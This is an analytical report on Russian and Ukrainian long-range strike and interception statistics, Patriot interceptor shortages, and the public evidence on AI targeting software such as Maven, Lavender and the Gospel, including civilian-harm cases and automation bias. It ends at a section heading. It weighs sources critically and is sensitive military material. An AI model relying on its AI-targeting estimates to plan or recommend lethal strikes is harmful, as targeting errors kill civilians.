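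Marcus Welsch compiles the best series of launch figures each month from the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports, for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation and the Kyiv Dialogue, a German-Ukrainian forum. The table's October 2025 figures come from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*, and its April 2026 figures come from *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026). The last row uses *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), which covers only night-time attacks.

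| Month | Long-range drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles | Drones stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 1,900 | 42 | 33 | Not given | Not given | CSIS |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 162 | 108 | 80% | About 15% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 91 | 48 | 89% | 17% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 82 | 94 | 90% | Not given | Welsch |
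| July 2026 | 4,861 | 253 | 123 | 87% | 28% | Welsch |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | At least 159 missiles of both kinds | | 82% | About 8% (September to November) | Owl Insight, NV |

The drone column includes decoys, which made up about a third of the April total. In April, 722 drones got past the defences, and 595 of them hit a target.

The combined number of drones and missiles launched is a poor guide to how much explosive gets through. Russia launched about 700 fewer munitions in July than in June, but the weight of explosive that got through doubled to about 87 tonnes, because cruise missile launches tripled and Ukraine stopped fewer of them.

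Counts of missiles by type are less reliable than counts of drones. For October 2025, CSIS gives 148 ballistic and 74 cruise missiles, while the Kyiv Dialogue's series gives 108 and 162. In August 2026 CSIS wrote that Russia had fired 167 ballistic missiles since January. That number must be incomplete. Welsch counted 123 in July alone, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) gives 126 for the same month. Either figure would leave at most 44 for the first half of the year, fewer than the 48 fired in April alone. The CSIS interception rate of 10.2 per cent for 2026 is based on the same data and deserves the same caution.

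Owl Insight lists at least 159 missiles launched in November but at least 194 shot down, probably because the Air Force reported some interceptions without the matching launches.

The decline in drone interceptions is easier to explain. Since summer 2026 Russian factories have been switching from propeller drones to jet-powered ones, which fly at 400 to 500 km/h and outrun many of Ukraine's cheap interceptors. Owl Insight's figures show that Ukraine stopped 73 per cent of the jet drones and 89 per cent of the rest in November. Its crews may be adapting, since President Volodymyr Zelensky said they had stopped only about 55 per cent of the jets in September, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*.

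The Ukrainian prime minister's forecast in Myronyshena's title also turned out too high. Owl Insight counted 2,809 jet drones in the month it covered, and daytime attacks are unlikely to explain the difference of 3,700. HUR's figures for Russian jet drone output have changed quickly. Citing HUR, Euromaidan Press gives up to 500 a month, Welsch about 3,000 in August and NV about 4,000 in October. Russia launched more than 2,700 in September, so the lowest figure was out of date by then.

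### Saving up for large attacks

Russia fires its drones almost as fast as it builds them but often saves its missiles, because in the salvo model missiles fired together are harder to stop. If Russia fired its Kh-101s as they left the factory, at 80 a month, fewer than three would arrive each night and Ukraine would stop most of them. Two weeks' output fired together would make a salvo of about 37, which may be more than the batteries around one city can engage. On the night of 2 November 2026 Russia launched 84 missiles, close to two weeks' output of the five long-range types. Later that month it fired about 100 in one attack, according to NV.

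Russia's mass attacks have become larger and more frequent. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (2025) found that the average wave grew from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, while the gap between major strikes shrank from about a month to as little as two days. One attack in September 2025 involved more than 800, according to CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes*. By April 2026, Russia was launching more than 500 drones within 24 hours about four times a month.

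CSIS argues that Russia now launches whatever its factories produce, with little coordination. It points out that in 2024 monthly launches of Shaheds and cruise missiles tended to rise and fall together, while ballistic launches tended to move the other way, and that both links had almost vanished by October 2025. This is weak evidence, because the links could also vanish if commanders deliberately saved each type for different occasions. Welsch's data fit a mix of immediate use and stockpiling better. In each of the past four winters, Russia fired large waves of missiles it had held back over the summer, mostly at the power system. The waves began in December 2023, November 2024 and October 2025.

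Russia did not pause in the summer of 2026. It fired 376 missiles in July, the most Welsch has recorded in any month, but sent only three packages of 250 or more drones and missiles, below the usual five. Three months later, HUR's stock estimates had barely changed for most types, and Russia was still firing about 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month. Welsch's explanation, that Moscow was taking advantage of Ukraine's lack of Patriots, fits these numbers better than a last effort before the depots emptied, which the July launches alone could have suggested.

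It is less clear whether Russia has also stockpiled drones. HUR says Russia holds about 6,200 Gerans for autumn and winter. An analysis of serial numbers on drones fired up to mid-2026 found no sign of large stocks, according to Welsch. Even if HUR is right, the reserve would cover only about one month of launches at November's rate.

### Ukraine's donated missiles

Ukraine entered the war with few missiles that could reach far behind Russian lines. Britain sent Storm Shadow, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of about 250 km, in May 2023, and France followed with its own version, SCALP. The first American ATACMS arrived that October. Ukraine makes none of these missiles, so its supply depends on what foreign governments decide to send. The donors have also controlled how Ukraine uses them, and the United States did not allow ATACMS strikes inside Russia until November 2024.

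Outsiders can say little about how many donated munitions Ukraine has left, because the donors have not published full delivery counts. The Associated Press reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had fired its last ATACMS at the end of January. In November 2025 Ukraine's general staff announced a new ATACMS strike on Russian territory, so either some had remained or more had arrived.

Patriot is the donated weapon that Ukraine can least replace. Zelensky said in autumn 2026 that Ukraine was receiving only 12 interceptors a month, about a quarter of the number under President Joe Biden. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 more, including some that European governments had already paid for. Between September and late November Ukraine stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. Three months of deliveries at that rate would be 36 interceptors, or about 1.4 for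 each missile stopped. This estimate is rough, because Ukraine may have had some in stock and other systems may have made some of the interceptions, but it suggests that deliveries limit how many missiles Ukraine can stop. If Ukraine fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, 12 a month is enough to engage six of the roughly 120 that Russia was firing each month.

Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles has risen and fallen with the supply of interceptors before. On the night of 12 January 2026 its crews stopped two of 18, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026). The rate for the whole month was nearly 40 per cent, the highest since the previous August, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) linked the improvement to a possible delivery of Patriot interceptors. It fell to 17 per cent in April, after the United States had used large numbers of Patriot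 interceptors in the war with Iran. Shortages do not fully explain a low rate, because the steeper flight paths of Russia's missiles also make them harder to hit.

Some Russian missiles miss or fail on the way, so NV overstates the number that hit when it reports that the 92 per cent Ukraine did not intercept reached their targets. The 8 per cent interception rate is also approximate, because the total of 331 launches is an estimate.

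Ukraine's large interception totals are almost no use for judging this shortage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 attack drones and decoys but only 11 Iskander-M and North Korean KN-23 ballistic missiles. Ukraine brings down most of the drones with guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones, many of which it makes itself.

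### Ukraine's own drones and missiles

Ukraine has replaced much of what donors would not send for attacks inside Russia with its own weapons, mainly long-range drones. It does not usually disclose how many it launches, and the most detailed public series comes from Russia. Russia's defence ministry says it shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones between January and November 2026. The claimed daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500 in November, according to *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), a count by the Moscow business daily Коммерсантъ.

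These figures are a rough proxy for output. They leave out the drones that got through, and the ministry has reason to exaggerate. If its November count of 15,848 is accurate, Ukraine launched about 17,600 drones that month if the defences stopped 90 per cent of them, and about 21,100 if they stopped 75 per cent. Both estimates are too high if the ministry inflated its count. For comparison, Zelensky's production target for all of 2025 was 30,000 long-range drones, although the Russian count probably includes many smaller ones shot down near the border. The rise over the year is more believable than any single monthly total, because exaggerating by a constant factor would not change the trend.

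Ukraine also seems to save up drones for large attacks. Russia's count of Ukrainian drones shot down fell by 17 per cent between October and November, but the number of nights with more than 1,000 shot down rose from three to five. On the night of 16 November, Russia counted 1,441, the highest nightly total so far.

In Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), nearly half of the recorded attacks hit the oil and gas industry. They affected plants with about 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity, but the lost output is probably much smaller, because "affected" covers everything from a burnt storage tank to a closed refinery.

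Ukraine's missiles are scarcer and less proven than its drones. The best known is the Flamingo, a large cruise missile made by the Ukrainian company Fire Point, which said in August 2025 that it was building one a day and hoped to build seven a day by October. Hill's *Ukraine Update* says the missile has a heavy warhead but poor accuracy, and that Russian air defences often shoot it down when they can engage it. It describes an attack on a factory in Cheboksary, more than 900 km from Ukraine, in which one Flamingo struck the front of the main building and two drones hit another building. An attack on that scale doesn't show that Fire Point met its production goal.

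Ukraine's factories, like Russia's, need foreign parts and money, and each country bombs the other's plants. Output is therefore the least stable figure in an estimate of either country's stocks, and a forecast for more than a few months ahead should allow for large changes in it.

### Testing a claim about a producing state

A headline saying that Russia is running out of Kinzhals, the hypersonic missiles that its fighters launch, would name a specific type of missile and would probably be true. HUR counted about 100 in July, and NV has since reported about 50. Russia has suspended production because of the missile's poor accuracy, and there are no known imports. A stock of 50 would last five months if Russia fired ten a month, and less than two months if it fired 30.

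Fewer Kinzhals would not necessarily mean fewer missiles over Kyiv, because the plants that built them now build other ballistic missiles. Readers of a claim that one type of missile is running low should ask what the factories have switched to and whether total launches are falling too. They should also ask whether a production figure is a plan or a count of deliveries, and what the source stands to gain. In 2022 Ukrainian officials had reason to show that Russia was weakening, and in 2026 they have reason to show how badly Ukraine needs Patriots. Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) may be right both times, but an estimate deserves more trust when its figures for stock, output and use agree with independent launch counts.

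For a country that depends on donors, it is more useful to count the interceptors that have arrived than those promised. Ukraine's Patriot crews could have no missiles one week and 12 the next, depending on when Washington approves a delivery.

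## Judging what AI targeting systems add to a strike campaign

Russia already fires its Iskanders almost as fast as its factories build them, so software that found targets faster would not let it fire many more. American commanders had thousands of long-range missiles in stock when the war with Iran began, so the speed of staff work could matter for them. Palantir and many journalists credit AI with much of the campaign's pace, and critics blame it for civilian deaths. The public evidence for both claims is thin, though some of it is much better than the rest.

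### How Maven Smart System works

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on Palantir's documents, Pentagon demonstrations and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, to reconstruct how officers use the company's software.

An AI targeting system first gathers data. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, such as drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. Staff used to gather these from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

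Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst confirms or corrects each label. The Pentagon wanted help with this step because of the volume of images. An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

The confirmed objects appear on one map with friendly forces and the civilian population. Officers can rank the targets and select one. The software then lists the aircraft, ships or launchers that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. It also suggests a route and a munition, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). An officer approves the strike and sends the order from the same screen. Afterwards drones or satellites film the result, analysts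 judge the damage, and surviving targets go back on the list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

For a military that is short of missiles, the most important step is choosing the weapon. The public demonstrations compare options by time, distance and fuel, none of which shows how many missiles of each type are left. The software can conserve Tomahawks only if its users enter information showing that they are scarce.

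### Language models and the dispute over Claude

Palantir added language models, the technology behind chatbots, in late 2024. It chose Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. An officer can ask such a model a question in ordinary English instead of searching the data by hand. According to Klare, commanders could use Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It could also read damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Palantir's documents also describe more routine uses, such as searching the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

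Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. The Pentagon argues that it must be free to use software for every lawful purpose and that an over-restricted model could shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026)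 reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

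The military kept using Claude in Maven during the opening weeks of the war. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

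If Sankar is right, Claude was a replaceable part of the system. That could mean several models do the job about equally well, or that language models do not yet add much to targeting. Both officials had reason to make the change sound easy, and neither gave a measurement. The switch probably came after the April ceasefire, when staff had fewer targets to process and would have been less likely to notice a weaker model.

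### What limits the number of strikes

A strike needs an approved target, an aircraft or launcher to attack it, and a suitable weapon. The scarcest of them sets the pace:

strikes per day ≤ the smallest of (targets approved, attacks that aircraft and launchers can make, suitable weapons available that day)

Suppose a headquarters approves 100 targets a day, its aircraft and launchers can attack 400, and 40 per cent of targets need a long-range missile. Crews use 40 missiles a day, so a stock of 2,000 lasts 50 days. New software then raises approvals tenfold, to 1,000 a day. Strikes rise only fourfold, because the aircraft and launchers can still attack only 400 targets a day. Crews now use 160 missiles a day, and the stock lasts 12.5 days.

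The same software could help planners see which targets a cheaper bomb can reach. If that cuts the share of strikes that need a missile from 40 to 10 per cent, 400 strikes a day would use 40 missiles, as many as 100 strikes a day did before. Claims that AI empties stockpiles, or that it saves weapons, therefore need evidence about the choice of weapon as well as the number of targets.

In Gaza in May 2021, target approval was no longer what limited Israel's strikes. Its army had introduced the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, then the chief of staff, later said that Israeli intelligence used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day. The air force attacked about half of them. It had more targets than it could or wanted to strike, so doubling the Gospel's output would have achieved little.

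The evidence from Iran is harder to interpret. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, then settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*. If staff could have approved 1,000 targets every day, something else must have limited the pace, most likely the number of aircraft. The first night's strikes also included Tomahawks, which ships could not quickly reload. But staff may equally have used up a target list they had prepared before the war. In that case, the search for new targets would have set the pace, and AI would have made a larger difference after the first day than on it.

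The Pentagon could publish the number of approved targets waiting at the end of each day to show what was limiting its strikes. A long queue would mean that aircraft or weapons were the limit. If there were no queue and aircraft were returning with unused bombs, the limit would be the supply of targets. A congressional committee could ask for these numbers without learning the location of any target.

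### The speed claims

The most repeated figure comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She examined the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven had matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000. Manson's book quotes an anonymous official who said image recognition had increased speed tenfold and language models a further fivefold. An operator Manson interviewed for an earlier Bloomberg article thought he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

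| Claim | Who made it | Evidence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people match 2,000 | Probasco, repeated by CSIS | Interviews and exercises | A wartime cell from 2003 |
| Tenfold gain from image recognition | Anonymous official | None given | Not stated |
| Fivefold gain from language models | Anonymous official | None given | Not stated |
| 80 approvals an hour instead of 30 | One operator | His own estimate | His work without Maven |
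| Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Central Command | Count of targets struck | Nothing |

If 20 people did the work of 2,000, each was 100 times as productive, whereas the operator estimated a gain of less than three times in his own work. The two figures measure different things, since merging offices can shrink a staff without making anyone faster. Much else changed in the twenty years between the two cells, including satellite links and digital maps. People outside the cell, such as the contractors who train the image models, now do some of the work that the 2003 staff did. An exercise is also easier than a war, because its organisers know where the targets are. The study is good evidence that Maven lets a small staff handle a great deal of information, but weak evidence for the ratio of 100 to 1.

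The tenfold and fivefold gains are weaker still, because the official did not say what had become faster. If the two multiply, the total is fiftyfold. Suppose a target used to take an hour, including ten minutes for an officer and a lawyer to review it. Software that cut everything else to zero would still leave those ten minutes, so the largest possible gain is sixfold. At fifty times the old speed, the whole process takes 72 seconds. Claims of very large gains for a single target therefore imply that people spend less time checking it. (A headquarters can still raise its daily total without shortening the checks if it adds reviewers.)

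The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. That is hard to accept given the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the coalition struck nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month, by the US Air Force's tally. That is some 660 a day, twice the average over Iran. The coalition had about 1,800 aircraft, many more than the United States used against Iran, and four-fifths of the aim points were in support of ground troops, who could find many targets themselves. The comparison is unfair to Maven in some ways, but it shows that a large air force could strike many hundreds of targets a day without Maven.

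Many of the first day's targets were also fixed sites that planners could have chosen long before, since American forces had spent weeks gathering in the region and the United States had watched Iran's bases for decades. Nobody has published how many of the 1,000 targets were already on a list. Maven may have helped to compile any such list or assign aircraft to it, but striking a prepared list quickly does not require fast targeting. A better measure of speed would be the 4,000 targets that Caine said US forces found and struck in real time, or about 100 a day. The Pentagon has given no comparable number for an earlier campaign.

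### Trials with human planners

The US Air Force has run the closest thing to a controlled test of such software, a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In 2025 it gave battle managers and computer programs the same simulated problems, such as which aircraft to send against a target, and compared their plans.

In the second round, the software took about ten seconds to produce ten plans, while the human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. A general who worked on the trials cautioned that some of the software's plans were not fully workable; a plan might, for example, rely on a sensor that could not see through that day's cloud. The air force reported that in the third round, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' plans. The humans took around 19 minutes, and the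 software was up to 90 per cent faster.

These results deserve more trust than the claims in the table because people and software worked on the same problems. But the 97 per cent figure comes from the best of several programs, and a typical one presumably did worse. The service was testing software that it wants to buy, and published the results in press releases with little detail about the scoring. The programs were prototypes from several companies, so the trials do not measure Maven's performance.

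The trials covered planning, not the identification of targets, so they are evidence that software can plan workable attacks on a site faster than people can, but not that the site is the right one. They could also have tested whether AI saves weapons, since a planner with ten options is more likely to find one that uses a cheap bomb. However, the air force does not appear to have reported how many weapons, or which types, each plan would have used.

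### Mistakes in the machine and in the review

An image model can classify most objects correctly and still produce a target list that is mostly wrong. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are missile launchers. It finds 60 per cent of the launchers, or 120, and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other 9,800 objects, or 196. Only 120 of the 316 objects on its list, or 38 per cent, are launchers.

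| Share of false marks that reviewers catch | False targets left | Weapons fired, one at each | Share wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 140 | 14% |
| 50% | 98 | 218 | 45% |
| 0% | 196 | 316 | 62% |

Crews destroy the same 120 launchers in every row of the table, but they fire 56 per cent more weapons when reviewers catch half of the false marks instead of nine-tenths. Some of the extra weapons may kill civilians.

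An accuracy of 60 per cent is realistic for early versions of Maven. Manson's Bloomberg article reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Her book gives detection rates below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10, for the first models in unfamiliar terrain. These figures are several years old. Current models are presumably much better, but the Pentagon has not published their error rates.

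Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong strike. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven marked a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said the men inside were farm workers on their way home. He lost an arm and two of his friends died, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who ordered the attack mistook it for a threat.

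The review step works only if people are willing to disagree with the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with or without advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

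A short introductory course might therefore leave officers more prone to automation bias. But the participants were members of the public, and none faced the consequences of a real mistake. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse under time pressure.

Later experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also published in 2024, made the task resemble a drone strike. Participants judged whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When the robot disagreed, most participants changed their answers, and their accuracy fell. Because the advice was random, the experiments show how readily people defer to it, but not how often a good system would mislead them.

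In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as threats. In a 2024 study comparing Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis air defence system, Kahn, Probasco and a colleague argued that the army had trained its crews to trust Patriot's automatic mode, while the navy taught its crews to treat Aegis as a tool for carrying out the captain's intentions. On that account, the risk of such errors depends heavily on training, not only on the software.

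### The school at Minab

Critics of AI targeting most often cite the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from 157, reported by a United Nations mission, to 175. The school stands less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was once inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

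Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps still did not show the school as a civilian building, according to Klare. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The newsletter's headline exaggerates, because the officials named AI as one cause among several.

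Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was not citing evidence from the military's inquiry, which was still unpublished. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the military opened the inquiry in March and interviewed people involved in the strike but still had not released the results in July, and CNN found that it had delayed a related intelligence review.

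The accounts of March and September can both be true. If the building was on an old list of military sites, the first mistake was human and probably older than Maven. The software could then have passed the mistake on, and reviewers could have accepted its recommendation without looking at a recent picture. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the March statements because it draws on months of investigation, but it relies on officials' descriptions of a document that outsiders cannot read. Three facts from the inquiry would show how large a part AI played: who or what first put the building on the list, the date of the images the reviewers saw, and how long they looked at them.

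It is also possible that better use of AI would have prevented the strike. Image models can do the tedious work of comparing an old entry with new satellite images, and a wall built a decade earlier is easy to see from above.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's AI targeting after October 2023 comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. In 2024 he published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake.

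The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army preferred to use unguided bombs against junior militants, to save scarce precision munitions, and often attacked them at home. A long list of low-value targets can therefore lead an army to use less accurate weapons, which kill more people nearby.

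The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to check each target independently. Neither side has released documents. The six officers' accounts were consistent and included details embarrassing to the officers, which makes them more credible, but six accounts are too few to show how every unit worked.

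Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former US Navy intelligence officer, classes Lavender and the Gospel with Maven as systems that support decisions made by people. That description fits how the Israeli army designed the process, but it is little help in judging the quality of a decision made in 20 seconds.

Looser rules are the main alternative explanation for the deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Such an order would have caused many deaths even if analysts had chosen every target themselves. But analysts could not have named tens of thousands of junior militants by hand in a few weeks, so the software probably greatly increased the number of strikes under that order.

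### The Airwars study of Somalia

The United States began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has data from before and after that date. Shabibi compared the two years on either side in work that Airwars and The Intercept jointly published in November 2026. The numbers below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

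| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes account for about two-thirds of the increase, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the rest.

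The higher rate could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had not changed, a gap this large would still appear about one time in four. The study therefore does not establish that each strike became more dangerous. It also does not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because a large improvement would probably have produced a lower observed rate.

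Policy changes are a strong alternative explanation for the number of strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. That removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special forces in Africa, said that the standard of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The US command for Africa declared about 15 strikes in 2016 and 35 in 2017, more than doubling before Maven could have had any effect. The number then rose to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

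The records also have weaknesses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, and a change in who collects reports can change how many incidents are found. The same page lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The study's minimum for only four of those years is 104, so it presumably includes strikes that are less certain to be American.

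Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and without that information nobody can compare those strikes with the rest. A comparison that began in April 2017, after the rules had changed, would separate the effects of the new rules from those of the software better than the published comparison does.

### Old data, loose rules and human error

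Defenders of AI targeting say that in these cases people made the decisions and failed to update the data, and governments loosened the rules. The Georgia Tech essay makes a careful version of this argument, that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

In May 1999 an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five JDAMs and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency's building but got its location wrong, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The bombs hit where the crew aimed them. No AI system was involved in the mistake, which closely resembles the one Central Command first described at Minab.

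AI targeting software can increase the number of mistaken strikes by raising the number of targets, even if it lowers the error rate. Suppose one approved target in 1,000 is a wrongly identified civilian site. A campaign with 1,300 targets would contain about one such mistake, and one with 13,000 would contain about 13. If AI halved the error rate but let commanders approve ten times as many targets, there would still be five times as many mistakes. Although people would have made every one of them, the software would have contributed by making the larger campaign possible.

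Supporters can reply that the list of targets is finite, so faster strikes only cause the same mistakes earlier and may end the war sooner. That is plausible for a campaign against air bases and missile factories, but much less convincing for Gaza, where, according to the officers, the list grew to include tens of thousands of junior militants whom the army would not otherwise have attacked individually.

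Staffing matters to both sides' arguments. Automation bias becomes more dangerous as each reviewer handles more targets, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed staff cuts among the causes of the Minab strike. A military that uses AI to approve targets faster, then uses the time saved to cut reviewers, gives up much of the accuracy the software could have provided.

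## Judging what AI and autonomy inside the weapon add

Reviewers can catch a mistake in a target list before anyone fires, but after launch the result depends on the weapon and on whoever can still send it instructions. Manufacturers use "AI-enabled" and "autonomous" for everything from missiles that fly to a fixed point to drones that search for something to attack. Software inside the weapon could save munitions by making each one more likely to hit, and it could let armies use cheap drones instead of million-dollar missiles. There is fairly good evidence that it helps small drones hit targets despite jamming, but much weaker evidence that it lets cheap drones replace cruise missiles.

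### Four meanings of "AI-enabled"

The simplest function is navigation. A JDAM steers to its coordinates and a Tomahawk follows its stored map, but neither can detect whether the target is still there.

Some missiles, including the Tomahawk, also match images near the end of the flight. The JASSM does this with a heat-sensing camera. Image matching improves accuracy, but planners choose the site before launch.

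A weapon with lock-on follows a target that a person picked. The American Javelin anti-tank missile has done this since the 1990s. Newer image models let a drone costing a few hundred dollars do the same, even if the target moves or the pilot loses the video.

A few weapons choose their own targets within an area. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar's signal, then dives at the radar. It can do this with no human oversight, according to the technology site Mind Matters (2023). Recognising a radar signal is far easier than recognising a tank in a picture, so a weapon can be highly autonomous without advanced AI.

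| What the weapon does | Example | Who chooses the target | Question that exposes marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to a fixed point | JDAM | Planners, before launch | If the target moves after launch, where does the weapon go? |
| Matches images | Tomahawk, JASSM | Planners, before launch | Does it need a stored picture of this exact site? |
| Locks on | Javelin, many Ukrainian drones | An operator who sees the target | How far away is the drone when the operator lets go? |
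| Chooses within an area | Harpy | The weapon, from a list of target types | What will it attack, where and for how long, if nobody intervenes? |

The American company Anduril markets its Barracuda cruise missiles as autonomous air vehicles. A Tomahawk of the 1980s was also autonomous in the sense that nobody steered it after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026 that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people often confuse its categories. A buyer therefore learns more by asking when a person last saw the target than by asking whether the missile is autonomous.

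### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

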